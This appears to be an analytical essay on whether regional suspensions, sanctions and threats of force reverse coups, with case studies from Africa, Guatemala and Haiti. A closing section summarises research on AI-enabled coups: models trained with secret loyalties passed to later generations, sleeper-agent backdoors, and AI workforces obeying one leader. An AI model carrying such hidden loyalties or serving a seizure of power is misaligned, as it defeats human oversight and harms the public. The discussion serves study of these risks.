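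This is encouraging for organizations that condemn coups, but it is not an estimate of suspension's effect, because the study covers reactions in general. Thyne and colleagues partly address the selection problem by testing whether relations before the coup changed the effect. This helps because a government that has just lost an ally may condemn the new rulers whatever their prospects.

But foreign governments also consider how likely a junta is to survive. If they condemn weak juntas more readily than secure ones, the condemned juntas will fall sooner even if condemnation has no effect.

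A junta may also fall early without a return to civilian rule. Burkina Faso's first junta of 2022 lasted eight months before other soldiers overthrew it. The country was under AU suspension for all but a few days of that time. In a study that measured only how long juntas last, this case would count as evidence that outside pressure works.

### Do elections come sooner?

*In-Group We Trust, No More?* (Corda 2026) comes closest to measuring what regional organizations add. It covers all the sanctions that outsiders or neighbours imposed on African countries to promote democracy between 1990 and 2021. It includes 261 country-years (one country in one year) under sanctions, 174 of them with complete data.

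Sanctions had about four times the odds of success when an African organization such as the AU or ECOWAS took part as when the United States, the European Union or other outsiders acted without one. If sanctions without African participation succeeded in 10% of years, for example, a fourfold rise in the odds would lift that to about 31%. The estimate is imprecise, and the data are consistent with anything from twice to eight times the odds.

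Corda attributes this to legitimacy. The offender accepted the same rules as its fellow members in advance, and they usually let it save face. It can also be fairly confident that they will lift the sanctions once it complies. An outside power may be able to do more economic damage, but a junta can dismiss its demands as colonial meddling.

These successes are often modest. Corda took sanctions outcomes from a database and counted partial successes and negotiated settlements as well as total successes. Corda therefore also checked whether each country's scores from Freedom House, an American organization that rates political freedom, improved the following year. Political rights, which include elections, were more likely to improve when an African organization took part than when several outside powers acted without one. They were not clearly more likely to improve than under sanctions by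 a single outside power, and civil liberties were no more likely to improve in either comparison. Regional pressure may therefore bring elections forward without making the country much freer.

Corda used a two-stage model to account for selection. The first stage estimates how likely a country is to come under democracy sanctions, using factors such as coups, controversial elections and inflation. The second estimates the chance of success among sanctioned countries, allowing for hidden factors that influence both stages. In this model, African participation still increased the estimated chance of success.

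The model corrects for which countries come under sanctions, but not for which sanctions African organizations choose to join. These organizations usually act after coups, while Western governments also punish presidents who have been in office for decades. Corda includes coups in the first stage but not among the causes of success in the second. This matters because African coup leaders between 2002 and 2020 typically gave up power within weeks, whereas the United States and the EU had sanctions on Zimbabwe from 2002 until the data end, which alone could account for 20 years of unsuccessful sanctions. Corda's result holds in a check that accounts for how long sanctions have lasted, but some of the fourfold advantage may still come from comparing new juntas with long-established regimes.

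The study also can't show what suspension achieves without Western help. African organizations almost never acted alone (the AU's measures against part of the Comoros in 2007 and 2008 are the exception), so Corda is in effect comparing Western sanctions with and without African partners.

After 2014, the advantage disappeared. Corda blames the AU's inconsistency, pointing to takeovers it left unpunished and presidents it allowed to overstay their terms. The estimated fall is so steep that there were probably almost no successes left in that group, so the direction of the change is more believable than its exact size.

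Changes in world politics may also be part of the explanation. In Corda's data, countries that voted closely with China and Russia at the United Nations had about a quarter of the odds of success, and sanctions by several outside powers were also less successful after 2014.

### Reputation, money and institutions

The best evidence on reputation comes from states that left organizations voluntarily. *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States*, a chapter in a book by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025), finds that the damage to a state's risk ratings and investor confidence depends on the existing reputations of the state and the organization. It also finds that states withdrawing from economic organizations, which make up more than half of the total, suffered only limited material harm on average.

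They had expected this, partly because states choose when to leave an organization and tend to do so when it will do them little harm. States can often replace the lost benefits elsewhere. A suspended state doesn't choose the timing, so suspension could do it more harm.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas say that the book reaches many similar conclusions about suspensions. But most suspended states have just had a coup or a similar crisis, which would alarm investors anyway. An analyst who downgraded Niger in August 2023 could have cited the arrest of its president, the closed borders and the threat of war, as well as the AU's decision. Isolating the effect of suspension would require comparing Niger with similar countries that had coups but were not suspended, and there are hardly any.

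The evidence that suspension changes states internally is even weaker. Most suspended states eventually return, but von Borzyskowski and Vabulas stress that exit alone rarely causes deep change. Hosoi finds that the AU required a civilian-led transition or an election before it lifted sanctions. A country can therefore be readmitted without its courts becoming independent or its army leaving politics.

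Promoting democracy may not have been the main aim in every case, and Hellquist and Palestini warn against taking regional sanctions at face value as democracy promotion. A president who votes to suspend a neighbour after a coup may care less about restoring elections there than about deterring officers at home from attempting their own.

### Deterrence before and after 2020

For a while, the threat of suspension seemed to deter coups. *The African Union as a norm entrepreneur on military coups d’état* (Souaré 2014) records 88 successful coups in Africa between 1952 and 2012: 63 before 1990, 15 between 1990 and the Lomé Declaration of July 2000, and ten after it. The rate fell from about 1.4 a year in the 1990s to 0.8 after Lomé.

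In *Combating Coups D’État In Africa, 1950–2014*, Powell, Lasley and Schiel (2016) tested whether the prospect of African Union (AU) sanctions deterred plotters. They found a meaningful decline in coup activity, larger than the one associated with the end of the Cold War. The AU's anti-coup rule also seemed to work in countries where they expected the organization to have little leverage.

Both studies compare periods, so they avoid the bias that can arise when an organization chooses which juntas to suspend. But anything else that changed in Africa around 2000 could have produced the same decline. Souaré also credits regional organizations, international partners and "other factors". The finding about leverage could mean that officers feared exclusion even when it would do their country little harm, or equally that something besides the AU was making coups rarer everywhere.

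The decline also began too early for the AU to have caused all of it. The Institute for Security Studies' *Why aren't sanctions preventing coups in Africa?* reports that the average fell from 2.2 coups a year between 1960 and 1989 to 1.6 in the 1990s and 0.8 between 2000 and 2019, and attributes the whole decline to sanctions. But the AU did not exist until 2002, and its predecessor imposed no sanctions over coups in the 1990s. The first drop must have had other causes, which could also have contributed to the second.

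By September 2017, Africa had gone two years without a coup attempt, according to *Silent Guns* (Schiel and Powell, 2017). ACCORD, a South African conflict-resolution organization, calls this the longest such period since decolonization. It also quotes Kamissa Camara, who has served as Mali's foreign minister, as suggesting in October 2017 that "the time for coups is over", but soldiers took power in Mali less than three years later.

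Africa had ten successful coups between 2020 and 2025, not counting Chad. That is about 1.7 a year, twice the rate of the previous two decades. The increase is unlikely to be due to chance. If coups still occurred at random at 0.8 a year, the probability of ten or more in six years would be only about 1 in 40. Coups tend to cluster, though, so the true probability is higher.

The AU was still punishing coups. It suspended the country after nine of the ten coups, usually within days, and the tenth happened in Burkina Faso while the country was already suspended. Quick suspension was clearly not enough to prevent the new wave.

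Suspension may never have deterred many coups, or it may have deterred them until officers saw that coup leaders could survive it. Coup leaders in Mauritania and Egypt had returned to the AU as elected presidents by 2014, and the AU never suspended Zimbabwe after its coup. The timing fits the second explanation only loosely, because coups stayed rare until 2020. Officers may have needed a few more examples, or the earlier ones may have made little difference to them.

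Suspension may also still deter some officers, even though the pressure for coups has grown. Half of the ten coups took place in Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger, whose armies were fighting jihadist insurgencies. A soldier who thinks his government is losing a war may not care much whether the AU suspends his country. There might have been more coups without the AU's rule, but there is no way to count the coups that officers decided against.

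The AU's rule probably helped somewhat when conditions were already favourable. The two deterrence studies cover the years only up to 2012 and 2014, when coups were still rare, and anyone repeating them today would have to explain the rise in coups since 2020.

### Speed and severity

None of these studies separates the effect of acting quickly from the effect of acting harshly. Corda measures how severe the sanctions were but not how many days passed before they began. A check for how long sanctions have lasted doesn't measure that delay either, because it counts only from the day they were imposed.

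Corda treats sanctions as severe when they combine trade and financial restrictions, and concludes that severity does not explain success. Even this result is uncertain. Within the margin of error, severe sanctions could have anywhere from less than half to almost six times the odds of success of other sanctions. Severity could therefore matter a great deal, and this sample would be too small to show it.

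Practitioners tend to favor acting quickly. In guidance for policymakers, the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, advises that reversing a coup often takes "quick and decisive action" and that success depends on how much support and control the original leader retains. This advice is sensible, but it combines speed with severity. The leader's remaining support also complicates any judgment about speed, because outsiders can agree more quickly to defend a president who still commands part of the army, and such a president is also more likely to return without their help.

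A proper test would need the date each measure took effect, a graded scale of severity, and an estimate of how secure the junta was before anyone responded. It would have to include coups that went unpunished. It would also need delays unrelated to the junta's prospects. For example, a coup might fall just before a scheduled summit or during a holiday. The rotating chair of the AU's Peace and Security Council might also help, since the rotation is unrelated to the coup.

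The AU's record alone would not be enough to show whether faster responses change what happens after a coup. The AU usually decides within a week, so there are few slow responses to compare with fast ones. Most of the slow ones were slow because members were divided or wanted to negotiate, and those reasons could also affect the outcome. Even if fast action raised the share of juntas that gave up power from 40% to 60%, a very large effect, researchers would need about 200 coups, split evenly between fast and slow responses, to have a good chance of detecting it by the usual statistical standards.

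The events data that Thyne and colleagues used may be the best place to start. The records are dated, so researchers could use them to test whether an early reaction had more effect than a later one of the same kind.

### How ECOWAS lost three members

Harsher punishment can also fail by driving the target out of the organization. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger announced on 28 January 2024 that they were leaving ECOWAS, and their departure took effect a year later. ECOWAS went from 15 members to 12 and lost more than half of its land area and about a sixth of its population. It can no longer suspend any of the three or offer to restore their seats and votes in return for elections.

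ECOWAS had gone well beyond suspension in two of the cases. In January 2022, after Mali's junta proposed to stay in power for up to five more years, ECOWAS closed members' borders with Mali and froze the country's assets at the regional central bank. It lifted those measures in July, when the junta promised elections by early 2024, but the junta then postponed the presidential vote. After Niger's coup in July 2023, ECOWAS closed borders, stopped financial transactions and threatened to use force, while Nigeria cut off its electricity supply to Niger. Mali and Burkina Faso said they would treat an attack on Niger as an attack on themselves.

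In February 2024, four weeks after Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger gave notice that they would leave ECOWAS, the bloc lifted most of its sanctions on Niger. The elected president, Mohamed Bazoum, was still in detention. ECOWAS cited humanitarian reasons and hoped to keep the three countries from leaving, but other juntas could easily conclude that threatening to leave can get sanctions lifted.

The AU suspended the same three countries but imposed no trade embargo and did not endorse the proposed invasion, and they did not leave it. Guinea, which ECOWAS also suspended, stayed in ECOWAS. These cases suggest that suspension alone did not drive the three countries out of ECOWAS. Burkina Faso complicates the argument because ECOWAS never imposed a trade embargo on it, although Burkina Faso had sided with Niger.

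The juntas also had their own reasons to leave ECOWAS, which was pressing them for election dates they did not want to keep. Felicity Vabulas said in an interview (Khan 2025, *Dr. Felicity Vabulas on her book "Exit from International Organizations"*) that states leaving an organization often blame it to shift attention from their own conduct. Vabulas was discussing the three countries' announcement in September 2025 that they would also leave the International Criminal Court, which they accused of neo-colonial repression.

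Blaming ECOWAS was easier because many people already distrusted it. Corda describes anger among both rulers and citizens in Mali over the sanctions and in Niger over the threat of invasion, with critics calling regional blocs like ECOWAS pawns of foreign powers. If a regional organization's advantage comes from its legitimacy, punishment that seems foreign or excessive can destroy that advantage and make the next punishment less effective.

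Leaving also did less economic harm than it appeared to. All three countries stayed in a smaller West African union whose members share a currency and allow free movement among themselves, so they kept some economic ties with their neighbours. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas expect this kind of substitution to limit the material losses from withdrawal.

The departures may not be permanent, since about half of the states that withdraw from an organization later return. Withdrawals also don't usually destroy the organization. *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) casts doubt on any general link between withdrawals and an organization's death, but finds a higher risk when founding members leave. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger all helped to found ECOWAS in 1975.

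It is harder to measure how much influence ECOWAS has lost. In Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2026), von Borzyskowski and Vabulas say they wish they had had time to study how exits affect an organization's own legitimacy. ECOWAS could still act decisively for a government that wanted its help, as it did in Benin in December 2025. But it has less influence over juntas, because any junta it threatens can now point to three others that left and stayed in power.

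## When has outside pressure reversed a seizure of power?

Outside pressure has sometimes forced out people who seized power, usually by convincing the soldiers, officials and business owners they relied on that the takeover would fail. This took a week in Guatemala in 1993 and almost three years in Haiti. A quick first response did not guarantee success. ECOWAS imposed sanctions on Niger's junta four days after the 2023 coup and threatened to invade, but the junta stayed in power.

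In the table, every interval starts from the event in the second column.

| Country | Start | First demand or threat | First sanctions or force | Result | Forces at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guatemala | 25 May 1993, self-coup | Within 4 days | Within 4 days, US aid cut | President gone after 7 days | Business and then the army turned on him |
| Togo | 5 Feb 2005, army installs Faure Gnassingbé | 4 days | 14 days, ECOWAS sanctions | Stepped down after 20 days, then won an election | Street protests, but a loyal army |
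| The Gambia | 9 Dec 2016, Yahya Jammeh rejects his election defeat | 3 days | 41 days, troops enter | Agreed to leave after 43 days | Ministers and then the army chief deserted |
| Benin | 7 Dec 2025, soldiers announce a coup | Hours | Hours, air strikes | Coup failed the same day | Most of the army stayed loyal to the president |
| Haiti | 30 Sep 1991, coup | Same day | About a week, OAS embargo | Generals agreed to leave after almost 3 years | Army held together |
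| Niger | 26 Jul 2023, coup | 4 days | 4 days, ECOWAS sanctions | Junta stayed | Army command joined the coup |

### Why a ruler's supporters desert

A coup succeeds when enough officers expect it to. Outsiders can rarely arrest the general who leads it, but they can try to convince his colleagues that he will fall. The officials who run his ministries and the businesses that pay his taxes also weigh whether he will last.

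Suppose, with invented numbers, that a colonel who backs a new ruler gains one unit if the ruler survives and loses four if the ruler falls, because he would go to prison. A colonel who deserts gains and loses nothing. Backing the ruler makes sense only if:

chance of survival × 1 > chance of a fall × 4

A colonel therefore stays only if he thinks the ruler's chance of survival is above 80%. If he puts it at 90%, he stays. If foreign troops gather at the border and he lowers his estimate to 70%, he deserts, even though he still thinks the ruler will probably survive. His desertion then makes the other colonels less confident that the ruler will survive.

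The same reasoning explains how pressure can fail. If a deadline passes and nothing happens, the colonel again raises his estimate of the coup's chances. He also has no reason to desert if he expects to go to prison anyway.

### Guatemala and Togo: pressure without troops

President Jorge Serrano of Guatemala dissolved Congress, dismissed the judges of the two highest courts and began to rule by decree, as Amnesty International reported two days later in *Guatemala* (1993). The army supported him at first. The OAS convened its Permanent Council on the day of the self-coup. The United States cut off economic aid within four days and threatened to end Guatemala's preferential access to the American market, according to the Center for Global Development's *Déjà Coup and the Forgotten “Autogolpe”* (2009).

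The threat to trade was probably more frightening than the threat to aid. American development and food aid came to about $47 million in fiscal 1992, and training funds for the Guatemalan armed forces to only about $270,000, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Guatemalans and US Put Pressure On President to Restore Democracy*. Exporters had much more to lose from trade sanctions. *Issues, Threats, and Institutions* (Arceneaux and Pion-Berlin, 2007) describes business leaders' fear that sanctions could cripple the economy. On 31 May those leaders publicly called for a return to constitutional rule, joining unions, political parties, the Church and indigenous leaders. The OAS Secretary General warned Serrano to expect tough measures from the next meeting of foreign ministers.

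On 1 June the defence minister, General José García Samayoa, withdrew his support, and Serrano resigned and fled. (Arceneaux and Pion-Berlin date the self-coup to 29 May, which would shorten the episode to three days, but Amnesty was already protesting about it on 27 May.) The army then tried to install the vice-president, Gustavo Espina. Guatemalans protested, and the US Secretary of State, Warren Christopher, renewed the trade threat. Two days later the army and Espina gave way, and Congress appointed the country's human rights commissioner, Ramiro de León Carpio, as president.

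It is hard to say how much credit foreign governments deserve. An opinion piece from that June, The Christian Science Monitor's *Democracy Wins a Round in Guatemala*, argues that the threat of sanctions strengthened Serrano's opponents and eventually turned the army against him. Arceneaux and Pion-Berlin give more weight to the opponents, whose alliance gave the OAS its leverage. The case of Peru supports their view. The OAS had used the same procedure against Alberto Fujimori a year earlier, but his approval rating stayed above 70% for several months after his self-coup, so Peruvian officers had little reason to think he would fall.

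In Togo, the army named Faure Gnassingbé president hours after the death of his father, who had ruled for 38 years. ECOWAS leaders met in Niger four days later and demanded that he step down. They then spent ten days on mediation, which the European Parliament called fruitless in a resolution summarized by Parltrack, a database of its proceedings. On 19 February ECOWAS imposed sanctions, including a travel ban and an arms embargo. The embargo lasted six days, according to SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies the arms trade.

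Gnassingbé resigned late on 25 February, the same day the AU suspended Togo's authorities, but he had apparently decided to resign before the suspension. A Libyan official quoted in the Mail & Guardian's *Controversial Togo president steps down* (2005) said that Gnassingbé had told Muammar Gaddafi the night before that he would resign. Gnassingbé may, however, have expected the AU's decision.

He gave up very little by resigning. A few hours earlier, he had accepted his party's nomination for the April election and told supporters to organize "so that we don't let power slip out of our hands". The constitution had made the speaker of parliament, Fambaré Ouattara Natchaba, the lawful successor, and the African Union's *Communique of the Twenty-Fifth Meeting of the Peace and Security Council* (2005) demanded respect for the constitution's rules on succession. Parliament instead chose its deputy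 speaker, Abass Bonfoh, as interim president. ECOWAS (2005) accepted this as "the full return to constitutional legality" and lifted its sanctions.

Official results gave Gnassingbé about 60% of the vote on 24 April. The opposition alleged fraud, and United Nations investigators estimated that political violence killed between 400 and 500 people from February to May. ECOWAS had reversed his appointment, but the officers who appointed him never stopped supporting him. He was still in power when Review of Democracy published *Voting for Togo’s Personalist Dictatorship* (2025) to mark the coup's twentieth anniversary.

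### Troops for The Gambia and Benin

Yahya Jammeh had ruled The Gambia since his own coup in 1994. On 2 December 2016 he conceded on television that he had lost the previous day's election to Adama Barrow, but a week later he withdrew his concession. The AU's Peace and Security Council threatened "all necessary measures" on 12 December, and ECOWAS leaders made the same threat on 17 December. Diplomats understand the phrase to include force, as Paul Williams explains in The Global Observatory's *A New African Model of Coercion* (2017).

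West African presidents spent the next month trying to talk Jammeh into leaving. They failed, but their armies used the time to prepare. On 18 January troops, most of them Senegalese, moved towards the border, and a naval blockade began. Barrow took the oath of office in the Gambian embassy in Senegal on 19 January, and the troops crossed into The Gambia the same day. The force had about 7,000 troops, compared with about 1,000 in the Gambian army.

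As the deadline approached, several of Jammeh's ministers resigned, followed by his vice-president, and the head of the army pledged allegiance to Barrow. Jammeh agreed to leave on 21 January. *ECOWAS and the Restoration of Democracy in The Gambia* (Hartmann, 2017) concludes that the regime accepted defeat only when an invasion had become credible.

The threats may have been illegal. Williams points out that international law recognizes no right to invade a country to restore democracy. The UN Security Council backed ECOWAS's aims but, according to Hartmann, did not authorize military action. The best legal argument for intervening was that Barrow had invited the troops. Williams knew of no earlier case in which foreign forces had installed an elected president who had not yet governed.

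In Benin, the lawful president was already in office and could ask for help. On the morning of 7 December 2025, soldiers led by Lieutenant-Colonel Pascal Tigri announced on state television that they had removed President Patrice Talon. His government sent Nigeria two urgent requests for air support, according to bne IntelliNews' *Nigerian president praises military for helping foil Benin coup attempt* (2025). Nigerian jets attacked the plotters at the television station and a military camp near the airport in Cotonou, the largest city. Within hours, the government announced that the coup had failed.

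ECOWAS also ordered part of its standby force into Benin, with soldiers from Nigeria, Ghana, Ivory Coast and Sierra Leone. African Business' *Nigeria flexes muscles with Benin coup intervention* (2025) calls this the first military intervention to stop a coup under the bloc's 1999 security protocol.

Accounts differ on the role of foreign ground troops. Obasi, in *A Foiled Coup in Benin, and a Win for ECOWAS and Nigeria*, writes that Nigeria sent troops to Cotonou at the same time as the jets. The Jamestown Foundation's *Benin Coup Plot Tests Cross-Border Counterterrorism Readiness* says that defeating the coup took air support but no foreign ground troops. The timing favours the second view, because DW's *Benin* (2025) reported that Talon was already saying the situation was under control while ECOWAS was still deploying its soldiers.

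The Benin coup might have failed without outside help. A Beninese official quoted in ADF Magazine's *ECOWAS takes action sends message to thwart Benin coup* (2026) insisted that the army could have managed alone and that Talon asked for help to avoid heavy loss of life. Governments often make such claims, but this one is plausible because the plotters were already holed up when the jets attacked. A year later the authorities had detained about 80 people and Tigri was still on the run, according to allAfrica's *Bénin* (2026).

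### Haiti's three years

Haitian soldiers overthrew Jean-Bertrand Aristide, the country's first freely elected president, on 30 September 1991. The OAS response was among the fastest and harshest by any organization to a coup. It demanded his return the same day and imposed a trade embargo in early October.

The embargo hurt poor Haitians more than the officers. European countries had not joined it and kept shipping goods, including oil. The officers earned money from drugs and contraband, which the embargo did not stop. Poor Haitians had no such income, and parts of the country came close to famine, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Haiti* (1995). Haitian business owners asked for urgent meetings with the OAS, and Guatemalan business owners would later turn on Serrano, but the Haitian officers did not need business support in the way Serrano did.

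A worldwide UN oil and arms embargo in June 1993 had more effect. The army chief, General Raoul Cédras, agreed to talks, and on 3 July he and Aristide signed a ten-step agreement on Governors Island in New York. The order of the steps was a serious mistake, because sanctions were to end at the fourth step, once a new prime minister took office, before Cédras retired at the eighth and Aristide returned at the ninth. The sanctions ended in August, and the violence increased.

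On 11 October an American ship, the *Harlan County*, arrived in Haiti with about 200 American soldiers and 25 Canadian trainers. A hostile crowd at the port kept it from docking, and Washington ordered it to leave. Many analysts think this destroyed American credibility there. On 14 October gunmen murdered Aristide's justice minister.

Another year passed before the generals faced a threat they believed. The UN Security Council authorized force on 31 July 1994. On 15 September President Bill Clinton told the generals to leave or be forced out, and three days later, during negotiations with former president Jimmy Carter, they agreed to go. In *Address to the Nation on Haiti*, Clinton (1994) attributed the agreement to the "credible and imminent threat" of invasion and said that 61 American planes had been in the air.

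The sequence of events supports Clinton's claim, though he had an obvious interest in making it. The threat also nearly wrecked the talks. When General Philippe Biamby learned that paratroopers were on their way, he accused Carter's team of only pretending to be peacemakers, and the Haitians refused to continue, according to The Carter Center's *President Carter Leads Delegation to Negotiate Peace With Haiti*. The figurehead president, Émile Jonassaint, then accepted the deal.

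Aristide returned on 15 October 1994, having lost three years of a five-year term. During his exile the US Coast Guard intercepted almost 67,000 Haitians at sea.

### The ultimatum to Niger

ECOWAS gave the soldiers who had detained President Mohamed Bazoum of Niger one week to restore him. It announced sanctions the same day, 30 July 2023, and they took effect faster than those on Togo. But the army command had endorsed the coup a day after it began, saying it wanted to avoid bloodshed. ECOWAS therefore had to persuade officers to abandon a position they had already taken publicly.

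ECOWAS also had trouble convincing Niger's coup leaders that it would invade. Nigeria would have had to supply most of the troops, and on 5 August its Senate urged President Bola Tinubu to look for a political solution instead. The deadline passed the next day. On 10 August ECOWAS leaders ordered their standby force to get ready, and a week later their military chiefs said they had chosen a date to invade but did not reveal it. The force never went in. Obasi attributes the failure to divisions within Nigeria and the region.

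Each missed date gave Nigerien officers another reason to think the junta would last. The sanctions did real damage, and in October the junta cut its planned spending for the year by 40%. But ECOWAS lifted most of them in February 2024 without restoring Bazoum to office. In March 2025 the coup leader, General Abdourahamane Tiani, took office as president for a five-year term.

### Force, a lawful leader and divided soldiers

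A nearby army willing to fight was decisive in The Gambia and probably helped in Benin. Senegal surrounds The Gambia on land, and its government had wanted Jammeh gone for years because he supported rebels in southern Senegal. Niger has more than a hundred times The Gambia's area and a much larger army, and two of its neighbours had promised to fight on its side. Hartmann gives similar reasons for ECOWAS's failure to invade Ivory Coast in 2011, when Laurent Gbagbo had a battle-hardened army and friends in Ghana, Angola and South Africa. French and UN forces did most of the fighting there.

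Outside pressure can reverse a seizure of power without troops, as it did in Guatemala and Togo. Both countries depended on outsiders whom their rulers could not quickly replace. In Honduras in 2009, by contrast, the United States suspended aid but did not threaten trade sanctions, and the new government stayed in power.

A living, recognized leader gives officers someone to defect to. Gambian soldiers could pledge allegiance to Barrow because he was safe in Senegal and foreign governments had accepted his victory. Talon could call for air strikes because the plotters had not caught him. Recognition alone has not always been enough. Bazoum was also alive and recognized, but the junta held him and reportedly threatened to kill him if foreign troops invaded. Aristide spent three years in exile while internationally accepted as Haiti's president.

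Outside pressure also needs some division among the soldiers. Guatemala's defence minister and The Gambia's army chief could end a crisis by changing sides, and most of Benin's army never joined the plotters. By contrast, Haiti's officers had grown rich together, and Niger's commanders had united behind the coup within a day.

Outside pressure often came with a comfortable way out for the ruler. Jammeh flew to Equatorial Guinea with a fleet of luxury cars and, by one estimate, $11.4 million. The United States flew Cédras to Panama and agreed to release the Haitian leaders' frozen assets. Gnassingbé could still run for president. These deals are unfair to the victims, but the threat of punishment can make a ruler refuse to leave. Many observers think Jammeh rejected his defeat because a leading member of Barrow's coalition had said the new government would prosecute him.

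### Was speed decisive?

Speed was probably decisive only where soldiers had not yet settled the outcome. In Benin, a day's delay might have let the plotters capture Talon, and Nigeria would then have faced much the same choice as in Niger. Speed may also have mattered in Guatemala, where Serrano had promised to restore constitutional rule within 60 days. A similar promise had won Fujimori time in Peru.

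In other cases a fast response failed and a slower one worked. The OAS acted within days against Haiti's generals but failed to remove them. They gave up power almost three years later, under threat of invasion. In Sierra Leone, soldiers overthrew President Ahmad Tejan Kabbah in May 1997, and Nigerian forces attacked the junta about a week later but failed to dislodge it. A stronger ECOWAS force drove the junta out in February 1998, and Kabbah returned in March.

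The Gambia is weaker evidence that organizations can safely wait. Jammeh's legal term did not end until January, so he was still the lawful president for most of the 43 days. Neighbouring countries could prepare for a fixed date when his claim to office would end. An ordinary coup has no such date, and waiting usually helps the junta.

A success rate calculated from these six countries would be meaningless, because this section includes them for being well known and instructive. In five of the six, or 83%, the people who seized power left or failed. Adding the other six takeovers in ECOWAS countries from 2020 to 2025 (two each in Mali and Burkina Faso, and one each in Guinea and Guinea-Bissau) would lower the rate to five in 12, or 42%. Counting Togo as a failure because Gnassingbé came back, and Haiti because the reversal there took three years, would lower it to 25%.

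## Could outside pressure act before an AI-assisted seizure is entrenched?

Outside pressure would probably come too late to undo an AI-assisted seizure of power, in which people use AI systems for work that once needed many human supporters. The new rulers could secure themselves sooner than ordinary coup leaders, and outsiders would find fewer soldiers and officials to win over. Other countries would have a better chance of stopping it beforehand, during the years it takes a state to hand weapons and government posts over to AI systems. Nobody is known to have taken over a country this way, so this assessment rests on reasoning, a few laboratory results and comparisons with ordinary coups.

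### The argument of *AI-Enabled Coups*

Even a dictator needs people to fire the guns, process the arrests and keep the power stations running, and those people can refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this check. They mean AI that outperforms the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking, and robots that can replace soldiers. In April 2025 they thought such systems could plausibly arrive within five to ten years.

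One danger is a workforce of AI systems that openly obeys a single leader. In one scenario, an army hurriedly buys robot soldiers during a standoff with a rival power. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. The head of state can then give an illegal order and have the robots carry it out.

The head of an AI company could also keep the loyalty secret by replacing researchers with obedient AI systems and ordering those systems to build it into the next model. Each generation of models would pass the loyalty to the next, until one of them was designing or controlling weapons for the army. Researchers have already built experimental "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger activates a hidden aim.

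A few executives and officials could keep the strongest AI for themselves. If AI becomes as efficient as the human brain, the three researchers calculate, one project could command the equivalent of five million to 50 billion workers. This estimate is very rough, but even the low end is about a quarter of the number of people who do research and development worldwide today. One person in control of the project could use that workforce to plan a political campaign, break into military networks or design weapons in secret.

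All this could happen quickly. An AI system that thinks ten times as fast as a person and never sleeps does a month of human thinking in a day. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that AI will make three years' worth of progress in the first four months after it completely takes over AI research. A government that looked manageable at one annual summit could be far ahead of its neighbours by the next.

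The plotters might not need much of the army either. Sixty soldiers overthrew the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten carried out Ghana's coup of 1981. Forethought's third example is the 1964 coup by 150 soldiers against President Léon M'ba of Gabon, but French paratroopers put him back in office within two days. A coup that relies on a few soldiers is easy to start, but an outsider with troops nearby can reverse it fairly easily. With AI, a few people could start a coup and still be hard to dislodge.

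### Legal cover and foreign governments

A president could do much of this in the open. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson points out that a president can claim, as commander-in-chief, that military AI should follow orders, as drones always have. Davidson thinks a robot army answering only to the president would violate the spirit of the US Constitution, but he is not confident that the text forbids it. A leader with excellent AI advisers could also search for legal loopholes that human officers would dismiss but that a machine trained on the letter of the law might accept.

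Military AI could be trained to refuse illegal orders. This could make a coup harder than it is today, since machines, unlike soldiers, would not fear ending up on the losing side. But somebody has to decide in advance what counts as illegal. In Honduras in 2009, even the Supreme Court defended the coup, and military AI would have had to classify its orders as legal or illegal that same morning.

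The three researchers propose mostly domestic remedies. They want armies to buy from several AI suppliers, divide command among many officers and fit weapons with off-switches that people control. They also suggest that allied countries help oversee any single national AI project. Davidson is unenthusiastic about one country intervening in another's affairs, and expects that refusing to sell AI to autocracies would only delay them, because China would eventually supply them.

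Davidson, when asked, put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10% and called the number "very made up". Davidson supposed that two necessary steps each had a probability of about 40%, which gives 16%, and then rounded loosely. The figure shows how seriously Davidson takes the risk, but it is too rough to use in any calculation.

Later work has mostly extended the argument. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, a May 2026 Effective Altruism Forum post, discusses Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release to the public. The post concludes that such a model reduces the number of people needed for targeted disruption. Knocking out a telephone network could keep loyal commanders from sharing information in the first hours of a coup, though this is not the same as governing a country.

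Daniel Filan raised a more hopeful objection on AXRP. A company head who manages to hide a loyalty inside an AI system should worry that the system also has hidden aims of its own, and may decide not to give it an army. Davidson answers that the company could have better tests than outsiders do, and that executives willing to deploy a system widely have already accepted much of this risk. Filan's point would deter a cautious executive, but perhaps not one willing to attempt a coup.

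### Less time, and fewer people to persuade

AI could give outside organizations less time to act before a seizure is entrenched, because a ruler with obedient machines would not need months to purge officers or find reliable judges. Even a prompt response could have little effect. Sanctions and threats have usually worked by persuading a ruler's supporters to desert, and machines do not have careers to protect or fear prison.

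Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ruler falls if 40% of the armed forces stop obeying. If machines make up part of the forces and all keep obeying, the desertions must come from the people who remain:

share of people who must desert = 40% ÷ people's share of the forces

In an all-human army, 40% of the soldiers have to desert for the ruler to fall. If machines do half the army's work, 80% of the soldiers have to desert. Once machines do more than 60% of the work, the ruler survives even if every soldier deserts.

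The middle of that range is worse than the arithmetic suggests, because pressure could stop working well before the machines outnumber the people. A colonel who needs four in ten colleagues to join in may take the risk, but one who needs eight in ten probably won't, and the colleagues will probably hold back for the same reason.

An automated force would still need technicians to charge, repair and update its machines. If 50 technicians could disable the whole force, outsiders would have to win over 50 people instead of 50,000, which could make their task easier unless the ruler had automated maintenance too. Opponents could also hack or destroy the machines.

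Organizations could use AI to speed up their own work, for instance by checking reports of troop movements or comparing a new law with earlier power grabs. This would help them recognize a seizure of power, but it would do little to speed up the decision on how to respond, which takes longest when governments disagree, as they did over Niger in 2023.

### The false coup in Paris

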